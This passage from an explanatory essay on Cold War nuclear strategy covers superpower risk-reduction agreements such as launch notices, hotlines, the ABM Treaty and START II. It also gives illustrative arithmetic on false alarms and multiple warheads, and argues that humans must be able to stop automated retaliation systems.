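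Kahn had already described a case in which such a link might matter. Suppose an American submarine accidentally fired missiles at the United States. Even if its commander reported the mistake in time, Soviet officers might see the explosions and fear that Washington would blame them. American leaders, knowing this, might fear a Soviet strike and decide to attack first. Each government would know that it had not started a war but would have only minutes to convince the other. Schelling suggested keeping Soviet observers in the United States permanently, so that in a crisis they could look for themselves and report home.

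Soviet officials emphasized the possibility that a deranged American pilot might attack on his own. Kahn thought a single aircraft was unlikely to start a war. In Cuba, however, a local Soviet commander shot down another U-2 against Moscow's wishes, and Jervis reports that this convinced Kennedy that the crisis was too dangerous to continue. On the same day, the Soviet defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, cabled his commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's approval.

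Each government could reduce the danger of unauthorized launch on its own, and had good reason to, since no leader wants subordinates starting a war. But strict central control makes a strike on the leadership more attractive to an enemy, so a state that prevents unauthorized launches this way may be more tempted to automate retaliation.

Soviet leaders were slower to accept that both sides should remove the reward for striking first. In a speech on 14 January 1960, Khrushchev announced large troop cuts and said that the Soviet Union would scatter and duplicate its missiles so that it could always hit back. The speech shows that he wanted a secure second strike for his own country, but not that he wanted the United States to have one. Kahn read it as a sign that the Soviet leadership was beginning to accept some Western ideas about deterrence while still seeking the ability to fight and survive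 a nuclear war.

Both superpowers wanted more time to decide whether to retaliate, but each was less careful to preserve the other's time. Soviet planners spent heavily on Perimeter, which could let a leader wait, and the Americans kept a general airborne in a command plane. When American Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in late 1983, Yuri Andropov complained of a new danger to the Soviet Union and announced that his country would respond by deploying weapons at sea that posed a matching threat to the United States.

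Limiting cost is the weakest of the five shared interests. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that when he visited President Eisenhower in 1959, both admitted that their commanders got money by warning that the other side would otherwise pull ahead. Schelling explained how better information could save money. Suppose each side feels safe as long as its rival has no more than twice as many missiles. A side with 100 missiles can stop building if it knows that the rival has 150. If it fears that the rival has 400, it will build another 100, and the rival may respond. The Soviet Union might therefore have gained if the Americans had known how few missiles it had, but it would have had to prove the number without revealing where the missiles were.

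However, Schelling was not very interested in savings and warned that stable forces could cost more than unstable ones. A country can also benefit from its rival's spending. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) suggests that the United States might have done better to let the Soviet Union waste money on Galosh, its missile defense system, which few American experts expected to work.

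The Cuban crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to reach agreements. According to an American account in the National Academies' *Future of Arms Control*, both were anxious for a deal on nuclear testing afterward. They still could not agree on inspection. The Americans wanted seven or eight visits a year to suspicious sites and the Soviets would accept only two or three, so the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. Kennedy also had to worry about opposition from his own military chiefs.

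### The joint statement of 1985

At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and that neither side would seek military superiority. They also agreed to have experts study the idea of centers for reducing nuclear risk.

The joint statement is better evidence than separate speeches because both governments had to accept the same words. Its first sentence states the premise of Schelling's theory, that both sides would lose a nuclear war. The promise not to seek superiority comes close to the theory's main conclusion, but the statement did not say which weapons gave a side superiority. Reagan was then promoting a missile defense that he considered protective, while the Soviet government considered it a bid for the kind of advantage both sides had just renounced.

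The two governments became more specific in June 1990, when George Bush and Gorbachev issued a statement calling for agreements that would make forces more survivable and "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike". The Soviet Union had now endorsed the argument Schelling made in his essay thirty years earlier. Jervis mostly credited changes inside the Soviet Union rather than clever ideas about weapons, since enormous obstacles under earlier leaders disappeared under Gorbachev.

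### Kahn on preventing doomsday machines

Kahn thought the superpowers also shared an interest in keeping others from getting doomsday machines. He did not expect either superpower to build one. In his *Daedalus* essay he called both "status quo powers", the United States because it had so much, and the Soviet Union because it had a good deal and expected to get more without great risks. He also did not think a state would build such a machine by mistake or hastily in a crisis, since the work would take too long.

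Kahn was more worried about an ambitious or desperate third country over the following ten to thirty years. He guessed that a doomsday machine might cost between $10 billion and $100 billion if work began in 1960, but many scientists expected the price to fall. Protected from attack by its machine, the owner could bully its neighbors and destroy two or three cities of any country that interfered, without having to threaten to destroy the world. Kahn's main example was China. He wrote that preventing such problems should be a major objective of arms control, and called this "one clear case of joint Soviet-United States interest".

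The essay falls short of proposing a ban because it does not say what an agreement would forbid, who would sign it or how anyone would check compliance. Kahn was as skeptical as Wohlstetter about bans that depended on finding hidden weapons. In a passage quoted by the Hudson Institute, the research organization he helped to found, he said it would be "child's play" for a nuclear state to hide hundreds of bombs after total disarmament.

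A doomsday machine deters nobody while it is hidden, but a state could build one in secret and announce it when it was ready. By then it would be too late to stop it by force, so an agreement would need a way to detect the project during construction.

Kahn's argument also does not carry over easily to a system like Perimeter. Perimeter would fire missiles that the Soviet Union already had, and the Soviet Union was one of the two powers Kahn expected to be cautious. The case for restraining it has to rest on accidents and loss of control, which worried Kahn more than his calm tone suggests. He put accidental war first on his list of ways a nuclear war might start, though he thought all of them unlikely. He said it would be hard to convince him that the risk was above 1 in 10 a year, but that even 1 in 100 would be unsatisfactory. At 1 in 100 a year, the chance of a war within 50 years would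 be about 40 percent.

### What the two sides did not share

Both superpowers tried to acquire the ability to carry out a counterforce strike, which is an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces. Neither would have had much use for that ability if both had wanted only to avoid war.

The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, where the Soviet bloc had larger conventional armies, and this meant threatening to use nuclear weapons first. Such a threat was hard to believe if the Soviet Union could always destroy American cities in return. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Jervis quotes, concluded that the United States could not accept a kind of crisis stability that ruled out using its strategic weapons first. On this view, protecting Soviet missiles would have made an accidental nuclear war less likely but left West Germany less safe.

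Jervis answered that a limited war might escalate even if neither side intended it, and that this risk would protect Europe without a counterforce advantage. His answer depends on both sides fearing a loss of control, so it also limits how far arms control should reduce that fear. If agreements made crises seem completely safe, leaders might provoke more of them, or act more boldly to frighten each other again.

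Schelling was willing to use that fear. In July 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, Kennedy read a memo by Schelling on how to use nuclear weapons if fighting broke out. Schelling argued that they should be used to show the Soviet leaders how much risk they were running, and that destroying the target was "incidental". According to Gavin, this could have meant a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later called the approach "a mug's game". If the United States used three weapons, he said, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would then use twelve, and so on until somebody decided to launch a full first strike instead.

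Khrushchev exploited the same fear when he threatened the Western position in Berlin. Both sides wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but each could gain an advantage by appearing less worried about one than its opponent. A government in this position may hesitate to fully reassure its rival, even about the risk of an accident with an automatic system.

### Did "strategic stability" describe anyone's policy?

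Strategists came to use "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither superpower could escape retaliation by striking first. Gavin argues that strategic stability was an American theory that American leaders never fully accepted. Richard Nixon signed the 1972 agreements limiting missiles and missile defenses, but he wanted nuclear superiority and did not believe the argument for them. The United States then spent enormous sums on accurate missiles, such as the MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5, which made the most sense for attacking Soviet forces.

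The Soviet side doesn't fit any better. Gavin says that Soviet officials found it bizarre to call missile defenses destabilizing. The Soviet Union also deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe. Its mobility made it hard to destroy, and American negotiators had themselves suggested mobility as a sign of a stabilizing weapon. Soviet officials could therefore say the SS-20 contributed to stability, while many Western Europeans saw it as a new threat.

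Gavin's deeper objection is that politics mattered more than weapons. Early theorists worried about surprise attacks and accidental wars because they misread Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of the First World War. Japan's attack in 1941 was a tactical surprise, but American leaders already knew that their demands had made war likely. Most historians now think that governments chose war in 1914 and were not dragged into it by mobilization timetables. Relations between the superpowers improved in 1963 after an unspoken bargain in which the United States would keep West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would stop pressing its demands on West Berlin. The United States still had a large nuclear advantage then. Détente broke down later in the 1970s, when the two sides' nuclear forces were much closer to equal.

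Jervis had already accepted much of this. He could find hardly any wars that both sides would have called off immediately after they began, and he thought arms control theorists had paid too little attention to politics. But he defended their central point. A nuclear war would be so destructive that it is hard to see how one could start unless somebody believed that war was coming anyway and that it was better to go first. He also noted that the theory asked states to "realize" their common interest in two senses, to understand it and to act on it. Evidence that they often failed to act on it does not prove that they had no such interest.

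The historical record is also a weak guide to this danger, because nobody in 1914 or 1941 had to decide within minutes, based on a radar screen, whether to launch weapons that could not be recalled. Gavin himself finds it understandable that strategists worried about this once missiles had drastically shortened the time for a decision.

His criticism most weakens the broad claim that both superpowers accepted being vulnerable and planned their forces accordingly, since neither did so consistently. Sobolev's speech, the letters of October 1962 and Malinovsky's cable give good support to the narrower claim that both wanted to avoid a war started by a false alarm or a disobedient officer. In 2013 Schelling recalled that "we knew that stability was a mutual goal". He was more careful in 1960, when he said it was still an open question whether the Russians were willing to go beyond the unspoken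 restraints they already observed.

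## Which agreements made false alarms and accidents less dangerous?

Between 1963 and 1989, the Soviet Union and the United States signed a series of agreements that did not limit weapons but made it harder to mistake a test, an accident or a false alarm for an attack. Governments can first help prevent a mistaken war by telling each other what to expect before a launch. After a launch, they can still compare what their sensors show, explain an accident or ask each other what is happening.

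### Before anyone sees an alarm

A test missile can look just like an attack for the first few minutes of its flight. In an agreement of 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at least 24 hours before every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* explains that this filled gaps left by earlier agreements. One from 1971 covered only missiles that would leave the launching country's territory in the other's direction. Another, from 1972, required warnings to ships and aircraft, but these only mark off a dangerous area and need not mention a missile.

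The 1988 notices can be vague. Each stays valid for four days, and the sender does not have to report a cancellation or a delay within that time. For a submarine launch, the sender need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean. Each side also decides how large an impact area to declare. This vagueness protects military secrets, but it means that an officer who sees a rocket on radar can check only whether it roughly fits the notice.

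*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported disruptions since the US-Russian launch notification agreement took effect. Russia notified the United States in November 2024 before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, even though this was an attack and not a test. Karakayev, the commander of Russia's rocket forces, confirmed in TASS's *Russia, US notify each other on every ICBM launch* that both sides still give at least 24 hours' notice. Either side can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. Alberque and colleagues take the lack of accusations since New START expired in February 2026 as a sign that both still comply, although the details are largely confidential. Under a separate 1989 agreement, each side also gives 14 days' notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise a year.

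A stray aircraft can also cause an alarm, as an American U-2 did over Siberia in 1962. In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing dangerous military activities. It requires their forces to avoid entering the other's territory by mistake, using lasers that could injure people, and interfering with command networks in ways that could cause harm. It also gives local commanders agreed signals for resolving incidents.

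The rule on command networks matters most for automated retaliation, because jamming could help set off a dead man's switch. But the agreement covers peacetime operations, and a country at war would probably jam its enemy anyway. There is no well-known case in which the agreement stopped a crisis. It was apparently still in use in April 2021, when the US Navy issued instructions for following it.

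### Getting the message to the right people

Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch reached the Russian Foreign Ministry but not the Defense Ministry. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) argues that the notice would have reached the Defense Ministry if Norway and Russia had arranged to send such notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Moscow.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defense Ministry. They exchange the notices that other agreements require, and their staff test the link every two hours. Earlier in the 1980s, Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed centers that would also watch for nuclear incidents and discuss nuclear doctrine. Soviet negotiators insisted on narrower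 duties, and the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* rules out any role in managing crises.

Either side may send other messages as a gesture of good will. The United States did so on 11 September 2001, when it had raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the center to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

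Nobody can show that this message prevented a crisis. Gottemoeller, who was the chief American negotiator of New START, and Zhukov think the centers reduce the risk of misunderstanding but concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. In 2022 the American center sent 1,182 New START notices and received 891. That exchange ended in 2023 after Russia suspended the treaty, but the centers kept handling launch notices and test messages.

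### When something has already gone wrong

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971 covers unplanned or still unexplained events. Its nine articles appear in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*.

| Article | Duty | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintain and improve safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, as each side "deems necessary" | A launch by a faulty weapon or a disobedient officer |
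| 2 | Report at once any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that may involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war; the weapon's owner tries to disarm or destroy it | An accident that looks like an attack |
| 3 | Report at once if warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and this could lead to war | An unknown object, or jamming that looks like the start of an attack |
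| 4 | Announce launches that will leave national territory in the other side's direction | A test that looks like an attack |
| 5 | In other unexplained nuclear incidents, act so as to avoid misunderstanding; each side may give or request information | Precautions that look like preparations for war |
| 6 | Use mainly the hotline for urgent messages | An explanation that arrives too late |
| 7–9 | Consult on problems and possible changes; no end date; in force from signature | None directly |

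Article 1 comes closest to dealing with automated retaliation, but it leaves each government to judge its own safeguards. The Soviet Union put Perimeter on duty in 1985 without breaking any specific rule in the article. Soviet leaders could also have argued that a launch by Perimeter was authorized, because they had to activate the system first.

A faulty American chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980, so Article 3, which covers unidentified objects and signs of interference, did not apply. At most, Article 5 allowed the United States to explain to Moscow why American bomber crews had started their engines. The duty in Article 2 to disarm or destroy a weapon might help with a bomb lost from an aircraft, but not with a missile that has already left its silo.

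The agreement is closer to what the Americans had wanted. Soviet negotiators had also asked for joint action against attacks by third countries and for restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The agreement has no withdrawal clause. The risk reduction centers now transmit the notices under Article 4.

### Asking the other side

The hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis originated in an American paper of December 1962, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to establish the link, which carries written messages. They first used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading toward the area were only going to investigate. War on the Rocks also reports its use during the 1973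 Arab-Israeli war and in October 2016, when President Obama warned Putin about cyber interference in the American election.

Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* places the American end in the Pentagon's command center and lists the agreement as still in force in January 2020. In 2023 a Russian deputy foreign minister said both sides still tested their communication channels.

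A hotline doesn't help if the side that made the mistake doesn't use it. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometers into Pakistan. India had hotlines to Pakistan but, according to Alberque and colleagues, did not use them and acknowledged the accident only 48 hours later. The two countries' agreement to announce missile tests did not help either, because it excludes cruise missiles and nobody had planned the launch.

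In the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to consult urgently whenever a nuclear conflict between them seemed possible. The Soviet Union had first proposed that the two countries give up using nuclear weapons against each other. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the text for the Americans, later called the result a "somewhat banal statement" that both countries wanted peace. Four months after the signing, the United States put its forces on higher alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without consulting Moscow first. The agreement has no end date, but it set up no new channel or procedure for the consultations.

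### Missiles aimed at the ocean

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. The United States removed the target data from some missiles and set others to land in the open ocean. A missile launched by a technical fault would then be less likely to destroy a city.

This "detargeting" does not make a false alarm less dangerous. A crew can reload the wartime targets in minutes or less and would do so while carrying out a launch order, so the pledge gives leaders no extra time to find out that a warning is wrong. Neither side can check that the other is keeping the pledge, because a missile looks the same from outside whatever targets are in its computer. China exchanged similar promises with Russia in September 1994 and with the United States in 1998.

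### The warning center that never opened

In June 2000 Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a joint center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems around the clock. Each side would report the time, place and direction of each launch it detected, the general type of missile, and when and where it was likely to land. They would begin with their own long-range missiles and later add shorter-range ones, space rockets and launches by other countries. An officer who saw something strange on a Russian screen could have checked it against data from the American sensors.

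Work stalled in 2001. The new Bush administration cared more about missile defense, and the United States and Russia could not agree on who would pay, who would be liable for damage, or how to handle taxes. Russia also refused to implement a related agreement on launch notices while the United States and NATO went ahead with missile defense in Europe. Talks resumed under Obama but made little progress, and the two sides gave up after Russia violated the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

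Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements about a real worry tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. The two governments shared a worry in this case. In 2008 Bush told Putin that he was afraid a misunderstood missile test could lead to nuclear war. But the governments did not care enough about this risk to set aside their dispute over missile defense.

The center would also have helped more with some alarms than with others. A government planning a surprise attack would be unlikely to report its own missiles, so its assurance that it had launched nothing would be weak evidence. It would have less reason to lie about another country's research rocket, the kind of launch that caused the 1995 alarm.

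### One rocket, followed from launch to decision

Suppose a radar crew sees a single rocket rising from the sea, which could be a research rocket or a missile headed for the capital. If, in a severe crisis, there are 10,000 attacks for every 1,000 harmless rockets among such sightings, the chance that this one is an attack is about 91 percent. If, in calm times, there are only 100 attacks for every 10,000 harmless rockets, the chance is about 1 percent. These are the same chances as in the earlier single-sensor example.

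Now suppose governments normally announce their launches. The crew receives notice of nine out of ten harmless rockets, and an attacker sends a false notice as cover in one attack out of a hundred. If there is a shared data center, it correctly identifies nine out of ten harmless rockets, and an attacker fools it in one attack out of a hundred. All these numbers are illustrative.

| What the crew knows | Chance of attack in calm times | Chance of attack in a crisis |
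|---|---|---|
| Radar track only, and nobody ever announces launches | 1% | 91% |
| A matching notice has arrived | 0.01% | 10% |
| Governments normally announce launches, but no notice has arrived | 9% | 99% |
| No notice has arrived, but the shared center identifies a harmless rocket | 0.1% | 52% |

In the crisis, for example, the crew receives a notice for 900 of the harmless rockets and a false notice for 100 of the attacks. A rocket with a matching notice has only a 10 percent chance of being an attack, far too low to justify a launch under the earlier cost table. The remaining 100 harmless rockets and 9,900 attacks come without a notice, so a rocket without one has a 99 percent chance of being an attack. This is above the launch threshold even for a state with well-protected missiles, which would have waited at 91 percent.

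A lost notice can therefore be more dangerous than having no notices at all, because the crew has learned to expect one. In calm times the chance of attack is still only 9 percent, so the government can wait, as Russia did in 1995. In a crisis, the shared center could make up for the lost notice by lowering the chance of attack to 52 percent, below the 67 percent threshold for a state with vulnerable missiles.

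A denial over the hotline would not change any of these numbers, because an attacker would send one too. The other government would have to say something the crew can check, such as where the rocket will come down. If the radar then shows the rocket heading there, the crew can largely rule out an attack on the capital. But this takes several minutes, and a missile from a nearby submarine might land in ten minutes. A hotline is more useful to a government that can wait until after the impact to decide whether to retaliate, since it can still listen to an explanation after a single explosion.

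### Why somebody must be able to stop the response

Each of these measures gives a government information that someone still has to act on. A machine set to launch on the radar track alone would fire at 91 percent in the crisis example, even if the shared center identified the rocket a minute later.

Designers could program the machine to read launch notices, which always contain the same few facts. An unexpected message like Armitage's would be much harder to program for. They also could not have the machine stop whenever the enemy denied attacking, because the enemy could then prevent retaliation by sending a denial before its missiles landed. A person can compare the denial with the number of missiles, the state of the crisis and what the other government has said before.

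Because Perimeter depends on actual explosions, there is more time for such messages, but they have to reach the right people. The hotline connects heads of government and the risk reduction centers connect two ministries, but none of the agreements gives the crew in the Russian bunker a line to Washington.

If an American missile hit Russia by accident after Russia's leaders had activated Perimeter, they could hear the American explanation and hold back the response, as long as they and their communications survived. If the explosion had cut their links to the bunker, the crew would have to decide without hearing the explanation. In the automatic mode that Khalin described, nobody in the bunker would make a decision.

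### China's arrangements with Russia and the United States

China has promised to notify Russia of many of its missile launches, but it has no such agreement with the United States. Most of China's long-range test missiles fly north or northeast, toward Russia, which pressed for an agreement and got one in October 2009.

| | United States and Russia | Russia and China | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
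| Launch notices | All intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, in any direction | Missiles with a range over 2,000 km fired in the other's general direction, and space rockets | No agreement, but China gave voluntary notice in 2024 and 2026 |
| Permitted exceptions | None | Two launches a year | Not applicable |
| Leaders' hotline | Since 1963 | Since 1998 | Since 1998 |
| Dangerous activities | Agreement of 1989 | Agreement of 1994 | Non-binding rules of 2014 and 2015 |

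China and Russia have agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before a launch and again within 48 hours after it, and they have extended the agreement to December 2030. The agreement exempts some launches, so the notices are incomplete. But because both sides know this, a launch without notice is less alarming.

Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons why China has avoided a similar agreement with the United States. American intelligence could learn from a notice when to watch a test, and notices would draw attention to how many missiles China tests, which in 2021 was more than the rest of the world combined. The two countries do not normally fire test missiles toward each other. Chinese officials also worry that safer encounters would make the American military bolder near China.

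Hotlines between the United States and China have not worked reliably, partly because the Chinese Communist Party wants to control direct contact with the United States. In August 2022 China broke off defense talks, and senior contacts did not properly resume until after a summit in November 2023.

China was more open on 25 September 2024, when it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980. It reportedly gave advance notice to the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. It notified Washington again before a submarine-launched test in 2026, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations. These notices are voluntary, so other countries cannot rely on getting them before future tests.

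### Would a three-way agreement work?

Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention launch notices. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks.

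ECFR proposed that the United States, Russia and China start with a three-way agreement on launch notices, and that China set up its own risk reduction center. The agreement would be fairly easy to put in place, since two of the three pairs of countries already exchange notices and China has shown that it can notify the United States. China may also need the notices more than it used to, because it is building its own early-warning system and will detect more launches that it has to interpret. Announcing only launches in certain directions also makes less sense now that China's missiles can fly so far and by such unusual routes.

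In May 2026 Alberque and colleagues thought Russia would almost certainly reject a three-way agreement, because it wanted Britain and France in any nuclear talks that went beyond Washington and Moscow. China took the same position. The Shenzhen declaration weakens this objection a little, since both countries agreed to a three-way dialogue without mentioning Britain or France. But a duty to report missile tests is much harder to accept than a dialogue, and China still argues that the United States and Russia should reduce their much larger arsenals first.

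Britain and France could join with little extra effort, because they already announce their launches under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement that China has refused to join. In 2023, Gottemoeller and Zhukov proposed an agreement among all five countries, in which China and Russia would show the others how their own notices work. This would meet Russia's demand, but more governments would have to agree.

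Among the United States, Russia and China, only the United States and China have no agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. They could sign a short one without Russia, modeled on the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, perhaps with a few exceptions like those in China's agreement with Russia. A three-way agreement would add a common format, and might let Beijing present the notices as cooperation among great powers rather than a concession to Washington. But if Russia insisted on including Britain and France, waiting for a three-way agreement would delay notices between China and the United States.

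## Which agreements reduced the pressure to launch quickly?

Launch notices and hotlines help a government judge an alarm, but they don't change how much it could lose by waiting, which depends on the weapons involved. Arms control can make waiting safer by limiting the weapons that threaten a government's second strike. The government then has less reason to launch on warning or to automate the decision.

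Arms limits need not involve deep cuts. In *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems* (1967), the economist Jerome Rothenberg argued that withdrawing "soft" weapons, which an enemy can easily destroy, would make deterrence more stable even if it shifted the balance of power. He also warned that an equal cut can hurt one side more because the two sides build their forces differently.

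### Why limit defenses?

Banning missile defenses can reduce the pressure to launch quickly, even though they destroy only other weapons. They work much better against retaliation than against a first strike. Suppose one side has 1,000 warheads and the other has 100 interceptors, each of which can stop one warhead. If the first side launches all 1,000 warheads in a surprise attack, 900 get through. But if the side with the interceptors strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the warheads, only 100 remain for retaliation, and the interceptors could stop them all. Real interceptors often miss, so no government could count on this result, but a government that faces such a defense still has a reason to launch before it loses any missiles.

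The 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory. Each country could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept one at a silo field.

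These exceptions did little harm to stability. Interceptors around silos protect missiles rather than cities, so they strengthen the ability to retaliate. The interceptors around Moscow might have stopped a few warheads aimed at the leadership, but not a large attack.

Other rules made it harder to turn a small defense into a national one quickly. The treaty banned interceptors at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, as well as launchers that could reload rapidly. New early-warning radars had to be on the country's edge and face outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors. The Soviet Union broke this rule by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and admitted the violation in 1989.

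Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly the satellites that photograph missile sites, and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, signed at the same time, contains the same promise (reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Schelling had pointed out that a side may build more missiles because it overestimates its rival's force. Satellites could correct such mistakes without inspectors on the ground. Neither text mentions the satellites that warn of an attack, although blinding those would be more dangerous in a crisis.

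### The arithmetic of multiple warheads

The superpowers had developed MIRVs partly to overwhelm missile defenses. The 1972 ABM Treaty removed much of that need, but they kept deploying MIRVs, which made missiles in silos much more tempting targets.

If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead independently has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile inside, the pair has a 96 percent chance. The table uses 100 percent to keep the arithmetic simple.

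| | Both sides have single-warhead missiles | Both sides have ten-warhead missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads needed to destroy 100 missiles in silos | 200 | 200 |
| Missiles the attacker has to fire | 200 | 20 |
| Missiles destroyed for each missile fired | 0.5 | 5 |
| Warheads destroyed for each warhead fired | 0.5 | 5 |

If each missile carries *m* warheads and each silo takes *w* of them, then

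**silos destroyed per missile fired = m/w**

An attacker destroys more missiles than it fires when each of its missiles carries more warheads than it takes to destroy one enemy missile. Suppose each side has 100 missiles, and destroying one takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys only 50 and has none left, while its victim still has 50. If each carries ten, the attacker can fire 20, destroy all 100 of its victim's missiles and keep 80 missiles with 800 warheads.

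The victim could still retaliate. At 96 percent, four of its ten-warhead missiles would survive on average, enough to destroy up to 40 targets, and its submarines at sea would survive too. But a country that could lose nearly all its silos to 20 missiles has a strong reason to launch on warning. MIRVs also make an alarm that shows only a few missiles harder to dismiss. Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because it showed only five missiles, but five missiles with ten warheads each could destroy 25 silos.

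MIRVs are less of a problem on submarines, which an enemy can't easily find, although accurate submarine warheads can still threaten the other side's silos.

### The ban that never took effect

START I, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service. START II, which George Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on all land-based intercontinental missiles. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II (1993)* gives the final limits as 3,500 deployed strategic warheads on each side, with up to 1,750 allowed on submarines, with or without MIRVs.

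This was the clearest attempt to write the stability argument into a treaty, but it ran into the problem Rothenberg had described. Russia kept most of its warheads on land, many of them on the SS-18, a heavy missile with ten warheads, while the United States kept more of its warheads at sea. The ban would therefore have forced Russia to rebuild much more of its force, and to buy hundreds of new single-warhead missiles if it wanted to reach the permitted total.

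The treaty also became tied to missile defense. The US Senate approved START II in 1996. Vladimir Putin signed Russia's ratification in May 2000, but it was conditional on the United States also approving an extension and several agreements related to the ABM Treaty. Congress never voted on that package, according to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

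The two countries had already signed a much looser agreement, the Moscow Treaty of May 2002. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but did not ban MIRVs, require either side to destroy warheads or add any inspections. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Hails Post-ABM Era as Moscow Treaty Comes Under Spotlight* (2002) records the Bush administration's defense of the treaty. Secretary of State Colin Powell saw no need to ban particular kinds of weapons given the new relationship with Russia. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the United States could not verify what Russia did with its warheads and did not need to, since neither side had an interest in cheating. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that, according to a State Department spokesman, President Bush was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads.

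Powell's argument was reasonable for 2002, when neither government expected a war. But a ban on land-based MIRVs matters most if relations later collapse, and by then it is much harder to negotiate. The United States gave up its own land-based MIRVs anyway, and by 2014 had reduced every Minuteman missile to a single warhead. Russia, free to keep its MIRVs, extended the life of the SS-18 and built new missiles with several warheads.

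### The missile that might have reached Moscow

Protecting missile silos does not help leaders who expect to die in the first minutes of a war. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles in Western Europe. It presented the plan as a response to Soviet missiles aimed at Europe, but Soviet leaders considered it a threatening escalation, according to the National Security Archive.

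In the CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982), the head of the agency's arms control staff explained why the Pershing II worried the Soviets much more than the older Pershing I. It could reach the western Soviet Union from West Germany, and Soviet sites on the Polish border would first detect it only 8 to 10 minutes before impact. It was also accurate enough to destroy buried command centers and missile sites. He thought the Soviets complained in public about range and flight time partly to hide their worry about the missile's accuracy, which would in effect waste their long investment in hardened bunkers.

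People still disagree about whether a Pershing II could have hit Moscow. The CIA memo gave its range as 1,800 kilometers, and its bases in southwestern Germany were about 2,000 kilometers from the city. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), concluded that it could not have reached Moscow from there. Soviet officials believed its range was 2,500 kilometers, which, according to the memo, was what the missile's contractor had originally claimed. The launchers were also mobile, and Lübeck, in the northeastern corner of West Germany, is just over 1,700 kilometers from Moscow. A cautious Soviet planner therefore could not have ruled out an attack on the capital even if the range was only 1,800 kilometers.

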